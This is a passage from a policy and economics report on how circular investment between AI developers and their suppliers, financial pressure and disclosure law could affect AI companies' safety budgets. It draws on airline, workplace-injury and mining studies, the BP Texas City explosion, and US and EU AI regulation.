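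The IMF wrote in April 2026 that the effect of circular financing on financial stability "appears modest currently". By October it described a "wrong-way risk", in which investments in a customer lose value just when the customer's orders dry up. Both statements can be true, because the risk could have been modest in April and grown with the investments.

### What does a safety dollar buy?

None of these institutions studied safety budgets. Circular investment could affect those budgets by making it unclear what a dollar of compute is worth.

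Suppose Larch pledges to spend $300 million a year on compute for safety research. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys 150 million chip-hours. Alder might instead charge $3 and compensate Larch by paying more for its shares. Larch would still spend the $300 million it pledged, but its researchers would get only 100 million chip-hours. Some nursing homes have moved money in a similar way, by paying high prices to companies with the same owners.

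There is good evidence that outsiders can't see the prices. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon's filings described a chip deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth close to $100 billion, only as an "amended commercial arrangement". Anthropic has since disclosed that the deal's minimum is $110 billion, or an average of $11 billion a year, but nobody can calculate a price per chip-hour without knowing how much compute that buys. The claim that any supplier has set a distorted price is still conjecture, and developers have a strong reason to bargain for a low one.

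A developer can avoid this problem by pledging a number of chip-hours or a share of its total chip-hours. A pledged share of compute spending also works if the developer pays the same price for all its compute. If it uses several suppliers, it could give safety researchers the chips with the highest listed price, so that the share of spending it reports for safety is larger than safety's share of chip-hours.

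### Would a supplier oppose safety work?

Investors who are also suppliers profit when a developer uses more compute. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that this dual role removes the usual discipline on spending, because high spending brings the investor revenue and helps justify the next, higher valuation.

A rough calculation supports the first half of this argument. Suppose Amazon keeps 35 cents of each dollar of cloud sales as profit, and Anthropic spends a dollar on Amazon's cloud services that it doesn't need. Amazon earns 35 cents as the supplier and loses about 15 cents as the owner of 14.7% of Anthropic, for a net gain of about 20 cents. An investor that sold nothing to Anthropic would lose money.

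Amazon also recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains from the rising value of its Anthropic stake in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). *The End of the Foundation Model Era* objects that Amazon valued its convertible notes using its own assumptions. But Amazon told Fortune that the gain followed a new funding round and the conversion of some notes into shares, so it didn't rest on Amazon's judgment alone.

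Suppliers can also profit from compute used for safety, however. Amazon earns the same amount from a chip-hour whether a researcher uses it to look for deception or to train a stronger model. OpenAI's new safety monitoring benefits its suppliers because it uses extra compute. A supplier has more reason to dislike a pause in training or a delayed release, which could slow the growth in orders. Circular investment therefore threatens promises to pause more than promises to fund safety research.

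Suppliers have little formal power to block a pause at Anthropic. In its filing, Anthropic describes the holders of its non-voting shares as mainly "strategic business partners". The founders control 50.1% of ordinary votes, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. Suppliers could still press the company informally, for example by offering customers that keep growing better terms on scarce chips or new funding.

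There is little evidence that circular investments make safety promises harder to trust. Morningstar considered whether Nvidia might push extra chips onto OpenAI to meet a sales target and concluded that Nvidia wasn't doing so. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in 2026 even though its suppliers Microsoft and Nvidia were shareholders. One pause doesn't rule out pressure in other cases, but it shows that a developer can make a costly decision even when its suppliers are investors.

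### When several funders lose money at once

Having five investors makes a developer little safer than having one if all five would run short of money at the same time. If Larch's sales are disappointing, Alder loses value on its shares in Larch and also sells fewer chips, so it has less money to invest just when Larch needs more. Larch's cloud supplier is in the same position. Even a developer with good sales could lose its funding because a supplier had lost money on a different customer.

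Some of this chain is well documented. Francis puts Nvidia's stakes in other companies at $99 billion in July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier. Analyst James Kisner told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed" to a fall in AI spending. When news broke in July that Nvidia might guarantee OpenAI's data center, the cost of insuring Nvidia's debt had its largest rise within a day since active trading began the previous November, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). Bond investors evidently thought that problems at OpenAI could hurt Nvidia.

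It is harder to say how far the losses would spread. *After the AI Bubble Bursts* (Eichengreen, 2026) argues that banks and insurers have little exposure to AI shares, and that loans from private funds to data center builders are the greater danger. Pension funds and insurers supply much of the money for these loans, and banks also lend to the private funds. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have large businesses outside AI and could choose to keep funding a developer through a bad year.

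A fall in OpenAI's value would almost automatically leave the OpenAI Foundation with less money to give to safety work. The effect on safety research inside developers is still conjecture. A developer that lost its funders might cut that research, especially if it had contracts it couldn't cancel, but it might instead delay a training run, raise prices or sell itself to a richer company.

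## Does financial pressure lead companies to cut safety?

No AI developer has published enough data to show how its safety budget changes when money is short. Economists have studied the question in older industries, using accidents, injuries and product recalls to judge how much companies were doing for safety. Most of their studies link financial pressure to worse safety, but the effects are modest, and in some industries injuries rise when business is good.

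### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines are good subjects for this research because a serious accident is hard to hide. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin (profit before interest and taxes, as a share of sales), since an accident can reduce profits in the year it happens. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her data, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures, or one fewer accident in every four million flights.

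That basic estimate was imprecise, but it grew larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time. This makes it harder to attribute the pattern to managers who are bad at both making money and preventing accidents. The effect came mostly from small and midsize airlines, and for the largest ones she found no clear link between profits and accidents. She suggests that large airlines may have found it easier to raise money, or that federal inspectors may have given them less freedom to cut back. Several earlier studies had found little connection, though they used much less data.

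BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Unlike the earlier research, it found that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline ended up above or below its profit goal, it was 7% less likely to have an accident. One possible reason is that a small saving matters most to managers just short of a target, since those far above it don't need the saving and those far below it would still miss the target.

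### Debt and workplace injuries

The largest study of debt and safety, Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), matched injury records from 25,380 ordinary American workplaces to the finances of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by about 22 percentage points of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries per hour worked the following year. The effect is modest, but Cohn and Wardlaw note that it is larger than published estimates of how much a safety inspection with a fine reduces injuries.

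In the same data, companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself over time. They also caution that the debt result alone isn't strong evidence that debt causes injuries, since debt might rise for reasons that also make work more dangerous.

They therefore looked at three cases in which companies' cash changed for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004, a tax law let companies bring foreign profits home at a rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In 2007 and 2008, credit markets froze just as some companies had large debts due. Swings in the oil price gave oil producers more or less money to spend on their other businesses. Overall, injuries fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it, by roughly 8% to 12% for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow. The oil test is the weakest because only 19 of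 the companies in it produced oil, but any other explanation would have to fit all three cases.

Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, had more frequent and more severe product recalls. Companies with more debt due when the financial crisis began also recalled products more often. By contrast, Cohn and Wardlaw discuss a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe in which companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. That study's sample was small, and a company can make work more dangerous without breaking a rule that an inspector checks.

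Pressure from lenders may partly explain why companies with more debt tend to have more injuries. When a company breaches the terms of a loan, its lenders gain power to demand changes. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) links the resulting cost-cutting pressure to worse safety for ordinary employees. In remarks published by The Safety Mag, Wardlaw said that companies short of cash often pay their debts "at the expense of softer claims", whose value is harder to measure or takes longer to appear.

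Airlines provide a limited test of this explanation. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* tracked lost baggage and late flights, and found that service got worse when airlines were in financial distress but was better in bankruptcy than in distress. Bankruptcy lets a company stop paying many of its debts while it reorganizes, so a bankrupt airline may have more money for service than one still struggling to pay its lenders.

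Cohn and Wardlaw had to use injury data because companies generally don't track what they spend on workplace safety, a problem familiar from AI. An outsider who asked for that figure would often be requesting a number the company didn't have.

### Earnings targets

Even companies with enough cash can face financial pressure. Listed companies try to meet the profit forecasts that stock analysts publish, and missing one by a penny can lower the share price. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injuries at companies that met or just beat these forecasts with injuries at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The sample had more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

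OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety* reports that companies that barely met their financial targets had injury rates about 12% higher than other companies. One worker in 24 was injured each year, instead of one in 27. Injury rates were higher where workloads were heavier and where companies had made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which suggests that some companies hit their targets partly by working people harder and spending less on training and supervision.

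The companies that missed their forecasts did not have the most injuries, which suggests that poor results alone don't make companies dangerous. This fits Madsen's finding that airlines were less safe when they were close to their goals. A profitable AI developer could face the same kind of pressure once its shares are listed, because analysts would compare its results with forecasts every quarter.

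Analysts can also help, however. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies with more analysts following them have lower injury rates, and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Such a company may be safer on average and still cut corners in a quarter when it is about to miss a forecast. But analysts can only ask useful questions about what they can see, and there is no standard record of an AI developer's safety spending as there is of workplace injuries.

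### Booms can be dangerous too

Research on American metal mines shows why a company may not become safer when high demand makes it richer, even though the studies of debt suggest that richer companies should be safer. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) uses about three decades of world prices for 16 metals. A single mine has little influence over these prices, so a rise works almost like an experiment in which some mines suddenly earn more for what they produce.

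When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, injuries and illnesses per full-time worker rose by 0.15%, and inspectors found 0.13% more safety violations. Higher prices gave mines more money for equipment and training, but they also raised the value of the metal workers could have dug during each hour of training, and this second effect was stronger.

Charles and colleagues then separated the effect of having more money from the effect of a greater reward for producing more. Many mines belong to companies that also mine other metals. If the price of copper rises, a gold mine whose owner also mines copper may get some of the extra cash, but its gold is worth no more than before. Injuries fell in these cases, so more money did make mines safer when the reward for producing more stayed the same.

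Developers resemble the copper mine in this example more than the gold mine. Their money comes from customers who want more computing power than the developers can supply, so any chip a safety team is using can't serve a paying customer.

### Texas City

An investigation can show how a budget cut leads to an accident, which averages can't. On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that raises the octane of gasoline. They overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which overflowed into a drum that vented directly into the air. A truck with its engine running ignited the vapor. The explosions killed 15 people and injured 180.

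BP acquired the Texas City refinery through its merger with Amoco, and spending there had been falling for years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) cites an internal BP analysis that found that maintenance spending fell 41% during the 1990s. In 1999, BP's chief executive told business units to reduce cash costs by at least 25% from 1998 levels by 2001. Texas City came close to the target, but the head of one BP refinery refused to make the full cut, thinking it unsafe after so many earlier ones.

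Managers there cut maintenance and inspection staff, training courses, fire drills and safety committee meetings. Fixed costs fell by about 23% in a year. Capital spending to keep the plant running safely and comply with health, safety and environmental law fell by 45%, or $33 million. The two percentages cover different categories of spending, so they aren't strictly comparable.

Some of the cuts affected the unit that later exploded. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) found that the refinery had reduced the number of control board operators in that area from two to one, and in 2003 had given the remaining operator a third unit to run. A BP hazard review that year recommended a second operator during startups, but the refinery never assigned one. Cost also discouraged managers from replacing the drum with a flare, which burns off escaping vapor and would have prevented the accident or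 made it much less severe.

BP pushed for spending cuts despite warnings about the refinery's safety. A 2002 study commissioned by the company raised serious concerns about a major accident and recommended $235 million of extra maintenance spending. A second internal analysis that year blamed the refinery's poor condition on a decade of maintenance cuts. Within weeks of the first study, BP's refining leadership called its finances a "crisis" and told managers to curb spending. In 2004 executives asked refineries for another 25% cut. The refinery's 2005 safety plan listed, as a key risk, that the site "kills someone in the next 12-18 months".

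BP as a whole was earning billions of dollars a year, but its executives set demanding financial targets for a refinery they considered insufficiently profitable. The 2002 study called the refinery's record excellent on personal injuries, the usual measure of safety, because BP tracked and rewarded reductions in slips, falls and days off work. Those figures are a poor guide to whether a tower is about to overflow. An AI developer could similarly get better every year at stopping its chatbot from giving offensive answers while neglecting research on rare but much larger dangers.

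The investigators also found causes besides money. The tower's level gauge was badly calibrated, the operators were probably exhausted after at least 29 straight days of 12-hour shifts, and full compliance with an existing federal safety standard would likely have prevented the accident. BP agreed the accident was preventable. But after the board's chairman criticized the budget cuts in 2006, a spokesman said the company didn't understand the basis for some of the board's comments, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. Texas City is also famous because it ended in disaster, while many companies cut maintenance and never have an explosion. The case shows how cuts can cause harm, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

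The public learned the size of these cuts because federal investigators interviewed 370 witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. BP published audited accounts throughout. The board recommended that the government require companies to review the safety effects of budget cuts before making them, and its chairman argued that safety programs deserve as much scrutiny as financial controls. AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025) reports that the board had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations by 2025.

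### Why fixed costs concentrate cuts

When most of a company's costs are fixed by commitments it has already made, a small fall in revenue can require a very large cut in everything else.

Larch, the imaginary AI developer, has revenue of 100. It has committed 60 to compute and needs 20 for its core staff. Another 15 is discretionary spending, including 5 for safety research. That leaves a profit of 5. If revenue falls to 85 and Larch has to break even, it must cut 10, all of it from the discretionary 15.

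| | Before | Even cut | Safety protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 85 | 85 |
| Committed compute | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Core staff | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Safety research | 5 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Other discretionary work | 10 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Profit | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Larch's revenue falls by 15% and its total costs by about a tenth, but safety research falls by two-thirds. This can happen if managers treat every flexible budget alike, even if nobody at Larch is hostile to safety. To protect safety research completely, Larch would have to eliminate all other discretionary work, which might include research it needs for a competitive product next year.

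The result depends heavily on how much of its compute Larch can cancel. If it could cancel half, its flexible spending would be 45 instead of 15. An even cut of 10 would then reduce each flexible item by 22%, and safety research would fall only to 3.9.

Committed compute can also protect safety researchers' access to chips. If customers leave, Larch must still pay for chips that nobody is using. Taking chips away from safety researchers would then save nothing, and giving them more would cost nothing unless Larch could rent the chips out or train a new model on them. Financial pressure would therefore threaten safety researchers' salaries and payments to outside experts more than access to chips. Safety's share of compute could even rise while Larch was laying off safety researchers.

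### What the developers have committed to pay

In Anthropic's filing, Tully counts seven contracts for data center services and equipment, worth $630 billion in total. About 70% of that, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable.

Other counts are higher. Mowshowitz reads the same filing as showing roughly $800 billion of compute commitments, and Nolan's figure of $895.4 billion includes some obligations that aren't for compute. The counts evidently differ in which contracts they include, and Nolan's is also later. The total matters less for judging the risk to safety budgets than how much Anthropic must pay each year regardless of its sales.

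If the $441 billion were spread evenly over ten years, it would come to about $44 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion is equivalent to $67 billion a year, so the fixed payments would take about two-thirds of it, a little more than in Larch's case. The real payments won't be even, and Anthropic expects its revenue to keep growing. But if its revenue stopped growing, Larch's example would fit Anthropic quite well.

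Even a cancellable contract can be expensive to leave. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Anthropic would owe another $3.75 billion during the notice period, though it could keep using the chips. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that moving the work elsewhere in an emergency would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. Anthropic might still cancel in a serious downturn, because the contract costs $15 billion a year. SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic through xAI, can also cancel.

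OpenAI hasn't published its accounts, so no comparable figure exists. Altman wrote on X in November 2025 that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That number is now a year old, and he didn't say how much of it OpenAI could cancel or postpone. A total that mixes firm contracts with plans is little help in predicting which budgets would be cut in a bad year.

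### Distress or competition?

Fixed costs force cuts only when a company can't cover the shortfall another way, and Anthropic can. Its operations generated cash in the first half of 2026, and Tully puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter, which implies costs of about $15 billion, excluding share-based pay and similar items. If revenue fell by half and Anthropic cut nothing, it would lose about $6.6 billion a quarter, and $122 billion would last more than four years. The money would run out sooner because Anthropic's costs are rising, but the company would still have plenty of time to renegotiate contracts or raise prices before it had to cut a safety team.

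Financial distress is therefore a poor explanation for Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its original promise to pause training. The company cited its rivals, and the timing supports that. Distress is also a poor explanation for why OpenAI didn't give its Superalignment team the compute the team expected, since OpenAI's sales were growing quickly and investors were eager to fund it. OpenAI spends far more than it earns, so its managers have more reason to worry about money than Anthropic's do. But a company short of cash would normally slow all its research, and OpenAI was expanding.

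The mining study is a closer match to AI developers, because in a boom companies profit most by using scarce resources to produce more. A developer that delays a model for safety testing may also lose customers to a rival that doesn't, a pressure mines don't face when they stop for a safety inspection because they all sell at the world price. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to competitors if it doesn't build AI systems that help create their own successors. He also notes that the company won't slow down on its own.

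Financial and competitive pressures aren't entirely separate. Developers need enormous sums to keep up, and investors prefer to fund leaders. A company that falls behind could lose its funding within a year or two, so its managers may cut safety work now to avoid financial distress later. But if Larch were short of cash, it would cut both capabilities and safety research, whereas if it were racing a rival, it would expand capabilities research while cutting safety research or holding it flat. Outsiders who could see both budgets for a few years could tell which was happening.

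A developer may cut safety because it is short of money or because it is racing competitors, and different measures would help in each case. A large cash reserve protects safety spending in a downturn, but it doesn't slow a race and may fund one. Rules that apply to every developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, but they wouldn't help a company that couldn't pay its staff. For the same reason, strong financial accounts suggest that a developer is less likely to have to cut safety for lack of money, but they aren't evidence that it won't do so to compete.

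### What protects a safety budget

*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel's summary of their study, reports that the link between profit targets and workplace injuries was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with large government contracts. Governments often refuse to buy from companies with poor safety records. In each case, someone with power over the company made injuries expensive enough to get managers' attention.

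AI developers face some of the same forces. Their researchers are rarely in unions, but many joined because of safety and could easily find work elsewhere. Business customers want models that don't leak their data or make costly mistakes. Lawsuits and new laws make some failures expensive. Cutting safety can also hurt shareholders. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was about 6% lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in its injury rate, though they can't rule out other explanations.

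These forces mainly protect the safety work that customers or regulators can see. Savage, an economist who studies transportation, argues that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, even though it may be the most important feature of a flight, and he blames market failures. An AI company's customers have another reason not to pay for safety, which is that if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer. By contrast, a company usually has to compensate a worker injured in its factory.

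Protecting one kind of safety work can deepen the cuts to another. Suppose that 2 of Larch's 5 units of safety spending go to misuse filters, which its customers and regulators insist on, and the other 3 go to research on dangers that may be years away, which nobody is paying for. When revenue falls to 85, Larch can still spend only 5 on all its discretionary work. It keeps the filters at 2, which leaves 3 for work that used to cost 13. If it cuts that work evenly, the long-term research falls by 77%, from 3 to 0.7. Total safety spending falls by less than half, from 5 to 2.7, which looks better than the two-thirds cut in the original example even though the long-term research has been cut more.

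## What does the law make AI developers disclose?

Larch, the imaginary developer, could cut its long-term safety research by three-quarters without telling the public. In December 2026, no securities, AI or corporate law in the United States or the European Union required an AI developer to publish a safety budget. Some laws do punish false statements about safety, and a European code gives regulators grounds to ask whether the people who manage a model's risks have enough staff, money and compute.

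### What investors have a right to know

SEC staff review the filings of each US-listed company at least once every three years. Detailed rules specify much of what those filings contain, and the rest depends largely on materiality. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may never happen, such as an accident, courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would matter.

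A company can often keep quiet even about a material fact. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that investors can't sue under the SEC's main antifraud rule over an omission unless it makes something the company did say misleading. Larch could therefore say nothing about its safety budget. But if it announced that it had hired 50 safety researchers and left out that it had laid off 100, investors could argue that the half-truth had misled them.

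A new accounting standard, ASU 2024-03, will require listed companies to break down each main expense line in their accounts, including the single total for research and development. They will have to show how much went to employee pay, depreciation and a few other kinds of cost, and describe the remainder in words. The standard applies to financial years that start after December 15, 2026, so most companies will first use it in annual reports published in early 2028.

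The standard won't reveal safety spending, because it groups costs by type, not purpose. All researchers' salaries will go in the same row, and the cost of rented computing power will mostly go in the remainder.

### When is a false safety claim fraud?

Courts separate statements of fact, which investors can check and rely on, from vague praise that every company gives itself. Four things Larch might tell investors show the difference:

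| Larch's statement | Likely result if investors sue |
|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do." | Too vague |
| "We devote significant resources to safety." | Probably too vague |
| "We will devote 10% of our compute to safety research next year." | Fraud only if Larch didn't mean it or knew it couldn't do it |
| "Last year, 10% of our research compute went to safety research." (It was 3%.) | Fraud if Larch knew and the figure was material |

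The insurer Cigna had used wording much like the second statement. It said in its annual reports that it allocated "significant resources" to complying with regulations, and in 2019 a federal appeals court found such statements too generic for investors to rely on.

After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia in 2010, shareholders alleged that the company had praised its safety record while reporting falsely low injury rates. A judge let the case proceed, and the company that had bought Massey settled for $265 million.

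Promises are harder to challenge than reports about the past, since a company can honestly change its mind. An investor suing over OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge would have had to show that the company didn't intend to keep it in July 2023, and a shortage of chips in the following months wouldn't prove that. The law also protects listed companies' plans and forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings, unless they are made in an initial public offering.

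A company's liability for a false claim also depends on where it makes the claim. If a registration statement such as an S-1 contains a material falsehood, people who bought the shares it covers can sue the company without proving that anyone lied on purpose. If the falsehood is in a blog post or an earnings call, investors must usually prove intent or recklessness, and that they relied on the claim and lost money because of it. This antifraud rule also protects investors in private companies such as OpenAI.

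Even a clear lie might not cost investors anything. If Larch claims to spend 10% on safety but spends 3%, it has saved money, and its share price might not fall when the truth comes out. Anthropic's investors would have a better argument than most, because the company has warned them that staff might leave if it neglected safety. The SEC can bring a case without proving that investors lost money, but members of the public who never bought shares can't sue under these laws.

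### The new AI laws

California, New York and the European Union have written disclosure rules specifically for developers of advanced AI. All three decide which models to cover mainly by how many arithmetic operations were used to train them.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
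| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of the most capable models, generally those above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the public sees | A safety framework, and risk summaries for new models | The same | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to manage risk |
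| What regulators see | Summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents within 15 days | The same, but incidents within 72 hours, plus a list of major owners | Full model reports, and other evidence on request |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general and a new state office | European Commission's AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

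The revenue test in the two state laws includes affiliated companies, so Google DeepMind can't avoid it by having little revenue of its own.

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must cover. They include how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, uses outside evaluators and protects its models from theft, but not staffing, money or compute.

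SB 53 can make a spending pledge binding, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. If Larch's framework committed 10% of its research compute to reducing catastrophic risk, falling short would violate the law. Larch could still lower the figure if it published the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. But the compliance requirement also gives developers a good reason to keep numbers out of their frameworks.

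A false claim about safety spending might also break California's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain causes, such as a model that helps make biological weapons or escapes its developer's control. The ban would therefore probably cover an inflated figure for spending on research into controlling models, but probably not one for spending on protecting teenagers from harmful conversations.

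The attorney general wouldn't have to show that any investor lost money. But the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a company that defines safety loosely would have a defense. The fine is also small for the largest developers. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes.

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report problems to the authorities or to certain colleagues. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, and the company can't use a contract to stop them from reporting it. The law would have done little for a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team who told a reporter about missing compute, because it doesn't cover reports to the press, and a broken spending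 pledge isn't a violation unless the pledge is in the company's framework.

California lawmakers considered stronger checks. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the law would have required outside audits starting in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The final law only requires developers to describe their use of outside evaluators. Amendments also cut the top fine from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a later Assembly analysis. The law firm Steptoe also describes the final law as narrower than the first proposals.

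New York went through a similar process. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that amendments lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Unlike California's law, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to Davis Polk (2026).

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to disclose one kind of financial information, their ownership. A large private developer must tell the state who owns 5% or more of it, and update the filing every two years or after a material change. This could help a regulator identify suppliers that are also major shareholders. A listed company has to name only owners of 50% or more, and neither kind of company has to disclose what it spends.

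Both state laws could face a federal challenge. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for possible lawsuits against states over AI laws his administration considers too burdensome.

### Europe's rule on resources

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A voluntary code of practice gives these companies one way to show they comply. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but Euronews (2025) notes that the company must still follow the Act.

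The code is the closest thing to a legal rule about safety budgets. Its text, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to having senior management oversee the resources of the people responsible for managing systemic risk. These resources include staff, money, information and compute, and must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models".

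The code sets no minimum. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so a company that used 2% of its compute for this work and one that used 10% could both comply. The commitment also concerns people assigned responsibility for the risks of a company's models, so a team studying how to control systems that don't exist yet might fall outside it.

Teams that test models get more specific protection. Signatories must give them adequate compute budgets, staffing, engineering support and time. The code suggests at least 20 working days is appropriate for most risks and methods. A signatory would struggle to justify giving testers only days, which OpenAI reportedly did in spring 2025, before the code existed.

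The AI Office does see part of the evidence. A signatory must send it a report on each new model, including a description of the resources its testers had, and can redact the report only where national security law requires. For the wider commitment on staff, money and compute, the company must keep track of its key decisions about managing risk and show them to the office on request, though it can wait for that request before compiling the records.

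The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Investors and voters could not learn how much compute a testing team had, even though an official in Brussels could.

The European Commission can now evaluate AI models, restrict their sale and impose fines, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be about $138 million for Anthropic based on its 2025 revenue, and it will rise sharply once the calculation uses 2026 revenue. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on August 24, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk.

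The office has few people to study the answers. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100. Any fine would also have to be for breaking the Act, which has no rule on safety budgets. A signatory that gave its risk managers too few resources might find it harder to prove compliance, but officials would still have to connect the shortage to a duty in the Act, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

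### What Congress could add

Congress hasn't passed a comparable law. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would make developers submit advanced models to a government testing program, but the program wouldn't audit their budgets.

Anthropic (2026) proposed its own federal rules in June. Large developers would certify each year that they had followed their safety frameworks, with penalties for material misrepresentation, and would regularly hire an independent evaluator to review their risk reports. The evaluator could publish criticism but not confidential details, such as cost. An evaluator who found that a safety team had almost no compute could probably call the team's resources inadequate, but might not be able to publish the amount of compute.

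The proposal would not require developers to disclose their safety budgets. Its obligations would apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The government would need to know how much a private company spends on AI research and development to apply the second test.

### Who could cut a safety budget?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and so is OpenAI's business. Their directors must balance profit against a public benefit and consider the interests of people the company materially affects.

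Courts give directors a lot of freedom in striking this balance. If the directors are informed and have no conflict of interest, courts generally accept their decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A decision to halve safety's share of research compute would almost certainly pass if the directors could give a sensible reason. Only stockholders who own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

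A Delaware public benefit corporation must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The directors choose how to measure progress, so they could count safety papers and leave out the budget. Delaware law doesn't require them to publish the report or have it audited. A company can also give up the status, as xAI, then a Nevada public benefit corporation, did in 2024.

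The directors of OpenAI's business face a stricter duty. On questions of safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' returns. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had leverage over OpenAI's 2025 restructuring because they oversee charities, made this a condition of letting it proceed. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano joined, can demand safeguards and stop the release of a model.

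If a safety research budget counts as a question of safety and security, OpenAI's directors can't cut it simply to raise profits. They could still argue that spending the money elsewhere would serve the mission better. The conditions don't set a minimum safety research budget or require OpenAI to publish its budget, so the attorneys general would have to ask about a cut or hear of it from someone inside the company.

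Anthropic's executives could cut safety research, subject to the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors and, according to Anthropic's filing, can also remove them. The trustees could therefore respond to a cut by appointing directors willing to reverse it or replace the chief executive. However, the trust's power is over who sits on the board, and the trustees would first have to find out about the cut.

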